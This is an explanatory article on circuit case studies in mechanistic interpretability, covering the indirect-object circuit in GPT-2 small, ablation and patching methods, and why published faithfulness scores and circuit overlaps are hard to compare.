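# Comparing and generalising circuit case studies in mechanistic interpretability, and the benchmarks this requires

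## What is a circuit case study?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts that compute it. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but not the algorithm that the trained network runs. That algorithm is encoded in millions or billions of numbers set during training, so researchers have to work it out afterwards, much as a programmer might work out what a compiled program does without its source code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern field to the "Circuits" programme that Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020, which treated networks as interpretable pieces joined by understandable algorithms.

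Much of the best-known work since then consists of case studies. A team picks one behaviour of one model, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and looks for the parts of the model that produce it. The result is a circuit, which is a small subset of the model's parts and the connections between them. The team usually also describes what each part contributes.

### The transformer as a graph

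Nearly all of these studies concern transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

Inside the model, each token position has its own running vector of numbers, the residual stream. It starts out as a representation of the token itself, and layer after layer of components add to it. There are two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: at each position a head forms a "query", compares it with "keys" from that position and earlier ones, and brings in a mixture of "values" from wherever the match is best. MLP blocks (short for multi-layer perceptron) transform the information at one position at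 a time. Both kinds read from the stream and add their output back to it, and nothing gets erased, so the input to any component is simply the sum of everything that came before. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this as

y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_{i−1})

where y_0 is the initial representation of the tokens, f_i is the computation that component i performs and y_i is its output.

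The sum makes circuit analysis possible. Because each earlier output is a separate term, a researcher can ask how much component 3 contributes to the input of component 40, and can alter that contribution while leaving the others alone. Each contribution is an edge in a graph whose nodes are the components, and a circuit is a subgraph of this graph. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers did much of the early work, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in its graph, treating the query, key and value inputs of each head separately. Researchers choose how finely to divide the graph. Some split a head by token position, and others use single neurons as nodes.

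### Ablation and activation patching

To learn which components matter for a behaviour, researchers ablate them and see how the model's output changes. Ablating a component means replacing its output with something that carries no information about the task. Three kinds of replacement are common.

Zero ablation, the simplest choice, sets a component's output to 0. But 0 is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the output staying near its typical value. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried zero ablation and got noisy results. Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a set of reference prompts, which removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever they share. A third method inserts the component's output on a single other prompt. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit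 Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found all three in use across projects. They prefer values from another prompt, citing an argument by Lawrence Chan and colleagues that zeros and averages both push a model into internal states that no real text would produce. Hanna and colleagues think averages work about as well in practice.

Activation patching replaces the output of one component at a time with its value from another prompt. It takes three runs of the model, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls clean, corrupt and patched. For example, GPT-2 small completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the clean run, the experimenter feeds in this prompt and stores every component's output. The corrupt run uses a counterfactual input, an altered prompt that lacks the feature of interest. If "Sally"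 replaces the second "John", neither Mary nor John appears twice, and little in the prompt favours one over the other. In the patched run, the experimenter uses the original prompt again, but overwrites one component's output with its value from the corrupt run and lets the model recompute everything downstream. If the model's preference for "Mary" falls, that component was carrying information about the repeated name. The usual measure of this preference is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

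The swap can go in either direction. Patching a corrupt value into a clean run ("noising") tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while patching a clean value into a corrupt run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. For example, if two heads do the same job, noising either one alone changes very little, so neither appears to matter.

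### The indirect object study

Most later work follows the example of Wang and colleagues, who studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Each prompt names two people, then names one of them again as the giver of something, and the correct next word is the other name. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, filling the gaps from a list of 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the correct name roughly 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

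A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice, and answering with the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do something close to this.

They found the heads by working backwards from the output with a refinement of activation patching called path patching. Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect, including effects that pass through other heads, whereas path patching isolates the direct route from one head to a chosen destination. They held every other head at its value on the original prompt, swapped in the altered output of the head under test, and recorded what the destination would then receive. In a final run, they inserted only that recorded value at the destination and measured the logit difference.

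When the output was the destination, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them raised the logit difference. From the end of the prompt, these heads attend mostly to the correct name, with an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that they copy what they attend to, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name mover heads.

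Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect whether the name movers attend to Mary or John. Swapping these heads' outputs made the name movers attend more to John, so the heads must normally suppress attention to the repeated subject, hence the name "S-inhibition". Tracing one step further back identified heads that are active at the second "John" and detect the repetition.

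| Group | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the repeated name onto the token after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second occurrence to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from the repeated name |
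| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Push down the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names when the regular name movers are missing |

The table simplifies parts of the circuit. Three of the duplicate token and induction heads have such diffuse attention that Wang and colleagues labelled them "fuzzy". The backup heads were unexpected. When the team ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The eight listed are those above a cutoff that Wang and colleagues describe as arbitrary. The signal from the S-inhibition heads carries the location of the first "John" as well as the name, and the location affects the logit difference more than twice as much. By patching in these heads' outputs from prompts with different names or swapped positions, the team found that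 the logit difference follows, to within about 7%, the formula 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where position and name are each +1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one.

If the model works by detecting repetition, as this account holds, then repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence about Mary between the two clauses. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They concede that somebody could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

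### Scoring and comparing circuits

The standard test of a proposed circuit is faithfulness, which measures how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the heads outside their circuit, taking the averages over prompts from the same templates but with three unrelated names. Averages over the IOI prompts themselves would have preserved the information that a name is repeated. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, and they reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, a figure that depends on how the other heads are ablated.

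Hanna and colleagues use a version that also takes account of what the model scores with nothing left intact:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N the whole network, C the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ the network with everything ablated. Suppose the whole network scores 4.0, the circuit 3.3 and the fully ablated network 0.5. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80. Dividing 3.3 by 4.0, as Wang and colleagues do, would give 0.825. In this example, the two calculations would agree only if the fully ablated network scored zero. A value of 1 means the circuit's score equals the whole network's, and f can exceed 1 if the circuit omits components that lower the whole network's score, such as the negative name movers.

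A circuit can be highly faithful and still be missing components. Wang and colleagues built a 13-head circuit that left out the backup, negative and fuzzy heads, and it reproduced the full model's score about as well as their 26-head circuit. So they added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. They did when the removed heads were random sets or whole groups. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole of the original effect, and the 26-head circuit did no better than the 13-head one on that test. Wang and colleagues also checked for unnecessary heads and found that each of the 26 accounts for at least 1% of the logit difference in some setting. The 26-head circuit therefore describes the main route through the model well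 but the rest incompletely.

Comparing two circuits requires a different measure. The usual one is the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges (or components) that the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 have 140 distinct edges between them, so their index is 60/140, or about 0.43. Bhaskar and colleagues, comparing two circuits in a larger model, instead report the shared edges as a percentage of the smaller circuit, which would be 60% in this example.

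Overlap is also a poor guide to whether one circuit can perform another's task. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country of a given capital with one for naming the category of a given word. The Jaccard index of the two circuits' components was 0.58, a score that is the same in both directions. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

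### Other case studies, and automation

Conmy and colleagues describe several more studies that follow the same pattern. In the greater-than task, Michael Hanna and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and found attention heads that pick out the starting year and late MLP blocks that favour larger numbers. In the docstring task, Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak studied how a four-layer model without MLP blocks fills in the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. Induction heads continue a sequence that has occurred before. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that contains "Mr D urs ley" and later reaches "Mr D", where a pair of heads leads the model to predict "urs" as the next token. Such pairs were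 first described in a toy model and have since been found in other models, including GPT-2 small.

All of this took a lot of manual work, which Conmy and colleagues divide into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a score. They then decide how finely to divide the model, and finally patch repeatedly until only the necessary edges remain. The last step is mechanical enough to automate, and four methods for doing so recur in the literature.

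Conmy and colleagues proposed Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), an algorithm that works backwards from the model's output. It replaces the value of one edge at a time with its counterfactual value and permanently deletes the edge if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found.

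*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge at once. For each edge, EAP multiplies the change in the edge's value between the two prompts by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score responds to small changes in that value. It then keeps the edges with the largest results. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass regardless of model size, but the linear estimate can be far off. On the docstring task, it correlated only weakly with true patching effects (R² = 0.27).

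EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points (they settled on five) on the line between the counterfactual input and the original input. This finds edges that EAP misses when the score is flat at the original input but larger changes to the input would change it.

Learned masks give every edge a number between 0 and 1 that blends its normal value with its counterfactual one. An optimiser tunes all the numbers together to keep the output close to the full model's while shrinking most of them to zero. The edges whose numbers round to 1 form the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues ran their version on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, and found that 0.04% of them matched the full model's performance on a logic task.

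Each of these methods returns a list of edges, and a person still has to work out what the heads on the list do.

### Attribution graphs

A newer generation of case studies no longer uses heads and MLP blocks as the unit of analysis, because a single head or neuron tends to perform several unrelated functions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks do not naturally divide into their architectural components. Researchers at Anthropic therefore build circuits out of features, which are learned units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as "Texas" or "a word that rhymes". Only a few features are active at any moment.

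In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks using features. Substituting it for those blocks gives a "replacement model". On an 18-layer test model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original for only half of a varied set of prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers correct for these differences by fixing the attention patterns at their values in the original model and adding "error nodes" that supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. The output then matches the original's exactly, but the two models may still reach it in different ways. Next, the researchers compute how strongly each feature contributes to each later one and prune the weak links, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.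 The resulting attribution graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so they group related features by hand.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. In their introductory example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also shows a more direct path from Dallas to "Austin". Because a graph describes the replacement model, they treat it as a hypothesis and test it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

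Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The estimate is informal, with no fixed standard for "satisfying", and the published examples are all successes. The researchers call these examples "existence proofs" and concede that the sample is biased. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but cannot guarantee it.

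An attribution graph is also built with attention patterns fixed in advance, so it can show what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. The IOI study does explain why the name movers attend to Mary, by identifying the S-inhibition heads.

### What a case study says about anything else

These two studies differ in almost every part of their method. Wang and colleagues traced attention heads in GPT-2 small, averaged over thousands of prompts from 15 templates, ablated by substituting mean activations, and scored the result by logit difference. Lindsey and colleagues traced features in a commercial model, one prompt at a time, and judged the result by whether their interventions changed the answer as predicted. Even studies of GPT-2 small use different metrics. The greater-than study measures a difference in probabilities, for example, and there is no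 way to convert its results into logit differences or into the kind of result Lindsey and colleagues report.

Generalising a circuit beyond its original setting is no easier. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from the model they had studied. A small set of heads again drove the output directly, but some of them did not attend to the two names. Still, as Makou and colleagues point out, researchers habitually speak of "the IOI circuit", as though it belonged to the task. Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small, for one sentence format, using one kind of ablation and one score. Each case study fixes its own model, prompts, intervention and score, so it is unclear how far its findings apply elsewhere. If circuits recur, work on small models carries over to large ones that nobody has examined, but if they don't, Rai and colleagues observe,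 each model and each task will need a separate investigation.

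## Why are published circuit scores hard to compare?

Most circuit papers report a faithfulness score, but a circuit that scores 0.9 in one paper is not necessarily better than one that scores 0.8 in another. A circuit never runs on its own, so to score it, researchers have to decide what the rest of the network does, and they have decided this in many different ways.

### One circuit, two scores

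The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model prefers the right name to the wrong one by a logit difference of m(N) = 4, and a researcher tests a circuit C for this behaviour with mean ablation. The circuit scores m(C) = 3.5. With everything ablated the model scores m(∅) = 0, because averages over many prompts favour neither name. The faithfulness formula from the previous section gives

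f = (3.5 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.875

A second researcher tests the same circuit with counterfactual ablation, taking the replacement values from a prompt in which the two names have swapped roles. The ablated parts now push towards the wrong name. With everything ablated, the model behaves exactly as it would on the swapped prompt, so m(∅) = −4. The circuit has to overcome that push and reaches only m(C) = 2:

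f = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75

Neither researcher has made a mistake. But suppose the second researcher also reports a rival circuit with a score of 0.80. A reader of both papers would rank the rival below C (0.80 against 0.875), even though the rival scored higher on the only test used for both circuits. The scores also depend on the formula. If both researchers divided m(C) by m(N), as Wang and colleagues did, C would still score 0.875 under mean ablation but only 0.5 under counterfactual ablation.

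### The choices behind a score

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda had already compared several ablation types and output metrics for activation patching. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied a larger set of variations and found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to them. They list six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what value to insert, at which token positions, whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupt one, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it. They looked at seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. Four of the seven show the range:

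| Study | What the researchers replaced | Replacement value | Token positions | Output measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Heads outside the circuit | Mean over prompts with unrelated names | Only those where the circuit does not use the head | Logit difference |
| ACDC | Edges outside the circuit | Value from a corrupt prompt | All | KL divergence |
| Docstring | Heads inside the circuit, during a corrupt run | Value from the clean prompt | All | Share of prompts answered correctly |
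| Greater-than | Paths outside the circuit | Value from a corrupt prompt | All | Probability difference |

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The docstring test works in the opposite direction from the others. It restores the circuit's heads in a corrupt run and leaves everything else running, so parts outside the circuit can pick up the restored signal and contribute to the result.

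The choice of counterfactual input changes what the circuit has to do. In an IOI example from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the circuit has to choose the right name over a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name. The benchmark therefore fixes one counterfactual for each prompt.

They also point out that researchers use the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want to find the components that help the model do the task, in which case a higher score is always better. Others want to find every component that affects the task, including those that hurt performance, in which case the ideal score is 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies garden-path sentences, which mislead the reader partway through, and reports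 one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.07 and another with 3.48. Under the first goal, 3.48 would be a very good score, but the paper treats it as a likely sign that the circuit lacks many of the features that counteract the ones it includes.

### What happened to the 87%

Miller and colleagues used the IOI circuit as their main test case because it is the most studied language-model circuit. They kept the circuit fixed and varied the test that Wang and colleagues had used to give it a score of 87%.

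Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score to nearly 150%, according to the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong. Ablating with values from individual prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Prompts with the names in one order scored consistently higher than prompts with the names in the other order.

The circuit also scored higher when more prompts went into each average, and about four prompts were enough to reproduce the published 87%. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over so few prompts is still biased towards particular wrong names, so it pushes the model towards those names instead of just removing information. They think Wang and colleagues used such small averages by accident, because the code divided the requested number of prompts among the templates.

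Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher score. For example, suppose the full model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3 and 2. Both sets of scores average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's score. But prompt by prompt it recovers 75% and 200%, which averages to 137.5%.

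The real data are much more uneven than this. A few prompts gave scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model gives the two names almost equal probability, so that the ratio's denominator is near zero. Few prompts scored close to 100%. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while overshooting on some prompts and failing on others. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits diverge most from the full model, and found that the IOI and docstring circuits fail even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

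Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. The docstring circuit's score fell sharply when they limited the circuit to the token positions it specifies, and the score of its edge-level version rose sharply when they switched to mean ablation. The other circuit, in the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, helps the model recall which of three sports an athlete plays. Its score dropped to zero when they replaced averages with values from other prompts. A model that has lost all information about the athlete is still right a third of the time, but one that receives signals from a prompt about another sport will confidently predict that sport. This is the same effect as the −4 in the invented example. The original study aimed to locate where the recall happens, not to find a complete circuit, so the zero score does not refute it.

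### Is there a right way to ablate?

Some of these disagreements can be resolved. Miller and colleagues argue that the test should ablate edges if a researcher describes the circuit as a set of edges, and should account for token positions if the description names them. For other choices, they often see no clearly correct option, because the ablation partly defines the task.

Their clearest evidence comes from Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into tiny transformers, so the algorithm inside is known exactly. One of these programs computes, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge in the compiled model carries only information about positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with its value on another input therefore changes nothing, which makes the edge look unnecessary, but setting it to zero breaks the model.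 So whether this edge belongs to the "true" circuit depends on the ablation method, even in a fully understood model.

Conmy and colleagues defined the true circuits using zero ablation, but tested three circuit-finding methods that ablate with values from other inputs. The methods scored lower because they left out edges that their own ablation could not detect. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the true circuits and the methods, and made all three methods work on edges, every method recovered the true circuit perfectly.

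A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that there is a correct ablation once someone has asked a clear enough question. Zero ablation, for example, suits the question of how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. Miller and colleagues agreed and said they had meant the same thing. In their IOI example, zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes the machinery for deciding to output a name at all, while mean ablation over IOI prompts leaves that decision in place. They conceded to the same commenter that mean ablation over general web text would also remove it, so a full description of mean ablation has to include what the mean is taken over. On this view, the scores conflict because they measure different things, and most papers do not state which question they asked.

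### Does the score at least pick the better circuit?

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that changing the ablation changes the ranking of circuits as well as their scores. Researchers therefore can't ignore the scores and rely on the ranking instead.

Published circuit scores are hard to compare partly because the circuits vary widely in size. A larger circuit tends to reproduce more of the model's behaviour, and the whole network reproduces all of it, so a score means little without the circuit's size. In the versions that Geng and colleagues used, the IOI circuit has 963 edges and the docstring circuit has 24.

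For each circuit they measured two things. The first, F, is a standard faithfulness score, which is higher the closer the circuit's next-token probabilities are to the full model's (it is the KL divergence with a minus sign). They calculated it on 100 prompts under three ablations: zero, mean, and resampling, which takes values from other prompts. The second, Q, is the share of 100 further prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, mistakes included. For the greater-than task, they instead counted how often the circuit named a later year. They always measured Q under resampling. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W is the other, then faithfulness *misranks* the pair when

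Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

In their first experiment they used no circuit-finding method. They took circuits from four published studies and ten from InterpBench, a set of small models that researchers trained to contain known circuits. From each one they made up to 180 variants by swapping some of its components for others, anywhere from a single component to three quarters of the circuit. The table gives the share of pairs of variants that faithfulness misranked on the four published tasks. (The acronym task is to predict the letters of an acronym.)

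| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the greater-than task, faithfulness scores under zero ablation misranked more than half of the circuit pairs. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on Q. On IOI, however, mean ablation misranked more pairs than zero ablation did.

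The output metric and the ablation interact in ways that are hard to predict. When Geng and colleagues switched to logit difference to score the IOI variants under zero ablation, the misranking rate rose from 19.5% to 79%. On the greater-than task, the same switch cut the rate from 53% to 25%, so no metric is an obviously safe alternative.

In the second experiment, Geng and colleagues ran four real methods (ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a learned-mask method) 30 times each on all 14 tasks, and compared circuits that the same method had produced for the same task. On the four published tasks, with resampling for both F and Q, faithfulness misranked 13.2% of pairs for the learned masks and 24.4% for EAP-IG, with the other two methods in between.

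The misrankings are less serious than these percentages suggest, because many involved circuits with nearly equal Q. In half of the misranked pairs, the two circuits differed by no more than 0.67 percentage points on Q. Each circuit had 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement values, which makes 300 answers on most of these tasks, so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. Gaps that small could easily be due to chance. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a gap of five points or more. Under zero ablation, misranking was more common and the gaps were larger, with 506 of 2,192 pairs at five points or more.

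### The context explanation and its yardstick

Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. The new inputs may never occur in normal use, and a circuit can score well because it happens to work on them.

To test this, they picked 100 misranked pairs from the second experiment, all with a gap of at least half a point on Q and all misranked on both sets of prompts. They then undid part of the ablation by restoring some of the connections outside the circuits to the values that the full model computes on the same prompt, leaving the circuits unchanged. They tried up to 50 such restorations per pair, and counted a success if one of them gave the better circuit a higher faithfulness score on the first set of prompts and then again on the second. This worked for 96 of the 100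 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough, typically those leading into a single component.

The result shows that the ranking depends on the context, and often on a very small part of it. It is weaker evidence that the context had obscured which circuit was better. With only two possible orders and up to 50 attempts, some restorations might flip a ranking regardless of which circuit was better. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no matched random controls. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how many it can reverse.

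Q is meant to be the standard for which circuit is better, but it is also measured under an intervention. When F uses zero ablation and Q uses resampling, a misranked pair is one that the two ablations order differently, and the definition treats resampling's order as correct. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% on the greater-than task therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling order the circuits very differently, but it does not by itself show that resampling's order is right. When F and Q both use resampling, they differ only in the metric and the prompts.

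Geng and colleagues have evidence that Q tracks something real. The published IOI circuit agrees with the full model on 99% of prompts, and this falls steadily to 48% as they swap out more of its components. The InterpBench circuits all score above 97%. But the published docstring circuit scores only 34%, and circuits from three of the four methods score higher on average. On one InterpBench model, the known circuit scores 97.8% while the circuits that EAP-IG found average 100%, so Q ranks them above the circuit that the model's makers built in. Geng and colleagues accept that matching the model's answers does not prove that a circuit is the real mechanism, and they claim only a failure to rank circuits by behaviour.

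There is no obvious neutral way to score a circuit. Without an intervention on the rest of the model, testing any circuit means running the full model, so every circuit gets the same score. Geng and colleagues leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting its inputs.

Automated methods may make the problem worse because they search for whatever scores well. A commenter on *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, another LessWrong post, described something like this when pruning large graphs with zero or mean ablation. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can remove important ones whose effects cancel out, leaving a tiny circuit that gives the right answer but doesn't compute it the way the full model does. This is one person's informal report, but it fits what Geng and colleagues found.

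### Comparing the circuits instead of the scores

The number of parts that circuits share, which a researcher who distrusts the scores could count instead, also depends on unstated choices. Sheng and Fu (2026) show this in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, using a task in which they controlled almost everything.

Sheng and Fu trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to write proofs in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The model sees a few known facts and a goal, and has to produce the next command, which Lean users call a tactic. For example, given a proof of p and a proof of q, it has to prove "p and q" by writing the command that joins the two. Four of the nine tasks need one rule, and the other five need a combination of rules. Sheng and Fu know what each task requires because they generated the problems from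 fixed rules and randomised the names.

From each model they extracted three kinds of graph. The *core circuit* is a compact set of components that still gives the right prediction when the other candidate components are ablated. The *extended support graph* also includes the parts that read, write and route information around those components. The *fixed-loss pruning graph* is the smallest circuit they tested whose prediction error stays within a set limit. All three could reasonably appear in a paper as "the circuit".

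Sheng and Fu then compared an ordinary model with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. They used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the ten highest-scoring items from each. On problems that both models solved, the overlap was 0.163 for groups of connections, barely above the 0.155 expected from random choices weighted by score, and 0.666 for attention heads. The two models would therefore appear to work differently if a paper reported only the connections, but to share most of a circuit if it reported only the heads.

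The second conclusion comes from a tie-breaking rule. Sheng and Fu scored each head by counting the selected connections that run through it, and many heads had the same count. Their code broke ties in the order it listed the heads, so it tended to pick the same head numbers in both models. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.028. A different scoring method that produced no ties in the top ten gave an overlap of 0.006, about the level expected by chance.

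Low overlap between two models' circuits does not show that the models use different algorithms, because head 12 in one trained network may not do the same job as head 12 in another. High overlap may also mean little without a baseline. When Sheng and Fu extracted connections twice from the same sparse model, the two results had an overlap of about 0.8, but random selection from the same candidates gave 0.75 to 0.77.

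They trained models from three different starting points and ranked the models by circuit size. The ranking stayed the same when they extracted the core circuit again, and for the two larger graphs it stayed the same whether they treated each head's query and key as one part or two. But the ranking changed with the error budget. The models with the largest pruning graphs under the strictest budget had the second largest under the looser ones.

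Sheng and Fu propose that any study that extracts circuits should state

- which graph it reports, and the rule and threshold used to extract it
- how it scores components and breaks ties
- what overlap random selection would give
- whether it merges or separates queries and keys
- whether its claim rests on heads, connections or something else
- any control experiments that limit the conclusion.

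Their own evidence is narrow, since the main overlap comparison covers one pair of models and 16 matched cases for each set of problems. The models are also brittle, with accuracy falling from about 96% to under 1% when the problems contain unfamiliar distractors. But even an atypical example can show that a tie-breaking rule can create an apparent shared circuit, and reporting the proposed list would add only about a paragraph to a paper.

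For faithfulness scores, the list would also need to include the counterfactual inputs, the ablation, the output metric and the formula. These choices can change which circuit a researcher finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied several of them at once in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* and got many different IOI circuits from GPT-2 small.

### Which comparisons survive

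Scores are safest to compare when the methods were run on the same model and prompts, with the same counterfactuals, ablation, metric and circuit size. The scores then measure the same thing, and a large gap is informative. On one InterpBench model, Geng and colleagues found that circuits from EAP agreed with the full model on 26% of prompts, while circuits of the same size from EAP-IG agreed on all of them. Only a very unusual metric would reverse that ranking. On the docstring task, ACDC's circuits averaged 36.0% and the learned masks' averaged 37.2%, a difference too small to show which method is better.

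Repeating the comparison with other metrics provides useful evidence about which circuit is better, but it falls well short of proof. Geng and colleagues scored their automatically discovered circuits with three metrics under all three ablations. On the published tasks, when the three metrics agreed on which of two circuits was better, they matched the order given by Q in 5,220 comparisons and contradicted it in 1,354, so they were right about four times in five.

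Scores from different papers are not directly comparable, but if the papers list their circuits' components and edges, someone can put all the circuits through one test. Miller and colleagues did this, and they have released a software library, AutoCircuit, that makes it fairly easy. This works best for rival circuits for the same behaviour in the same model. Scores for different tasks remain hard to compare even under a shared procedure, because each task needs its own counterfactuals and some counterfactuals remove far more information than others. Geng and colleagues used one procedure to get 99% for the IOI circuit and 34% for the docstring circuit, but the difference does not show that Wang and colleagues did the better job with the IOI circuit.

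## Does a behaviour in one model have a single circuit?

Researchers who search twice for the same behaviour in the same model often find two different circuits, even with the same method and the same score. There are three possible reasons. The search may be noisy, so that a slightly different sample of prompts changes the result. The model may handle some prompts differently from others, in which case the researchers have treated several behaviours as one. Or the model may contain several circuits that do the job equally well, and the search returns one of them. Adding prompts reduces noise, and searching separately on each kind of prompt accounts for differences in how the model handles them. But if several circuits work equally well, more data won't single one out.

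### Noise from the sample of prompts

Most automated methods score every edge on each prompt, average the scores and keep the edges with the highest averages. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much these scores vary between prompts. When they computed exact patching effects for GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half its mean. With EAP, which uses a linear estimate of the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An edge near the cutoff can therefore be kept or dropped depending on which prompts are used.

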